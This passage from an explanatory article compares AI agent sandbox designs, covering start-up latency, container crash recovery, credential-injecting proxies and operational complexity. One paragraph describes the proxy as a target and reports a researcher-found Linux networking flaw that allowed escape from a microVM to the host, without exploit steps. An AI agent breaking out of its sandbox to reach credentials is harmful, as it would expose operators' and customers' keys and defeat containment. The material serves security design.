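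Those figures measure only the first output. A session that needs to run code still waits for a container, but later. Each file edit also has to pass between services instead of going straight to disk, and Anthropic does not report how much time this adds. Proxies that add credentials create further overhead because they decrypt and re-encrypt each request.

Start-up time matters most to operators who create many short-lived sandboxes. Docker warns that it adds up at dozens of new sandboxes per minute. Docker says its cloud sandboxes start in the "low hundreds of milliseconds", a figure repeated in Help Net Security's *Docker introduces OCI-based Kits to package agents and their guardrails* (2026).

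Keeping the loop outside the sandbox also lets a run continue after the container crashes. When everything ran in one container, a container failure ended the run, according to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*. Now the loop reports the failure to Claude as a tool error, and Claude can request a new container. The session log survives, but files and packages added since the old container started are presumably lost unless they were saved elsewhere, so the log may show that Claude created a chart that no longer exists.

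The larger drawback is complexity. The operator has to run a log, a vault and a proxy as well as the sandboxes. The model may also have to keep track of several environments at once, which Anthropic says earlier models could not do. Some programs have their own list of trusted certificate authorities and reject the proxy's certificates until configured to trust them. Vercel's firewall cannot add credentials to connections to PostgreSQL databases, so either code that queries such a database directly needs the password inside the sandbox, or the operator has to offer the query as a tool that runs outside it.

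The proxy also becomes a valuable target, because it holds the keys and can read the traffic it decrypts. Vercel's proxy runs on the same host as the microVM, so code that escaped to the host could probably reach the keys. In August 2026 Vercel offered $1 million in prizes for breaking its sandbox or its network controls. Yibelo's *PwnEscape* describes a flaw in Linux's networking code, found in response to that offer, that allowed an escape from the microVM to the host in the researchers' own test environment. A vault and proxy on separate machines would still protect the keys after an escape, as long as they accept only authenticated requests.

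The separation is worth this effort for a platform with many customers, because one stolen key could expose every customer. A developer working alone may reasonably prefer Docker's compromise, which keeps the agent next to its files and needs no separate session service.
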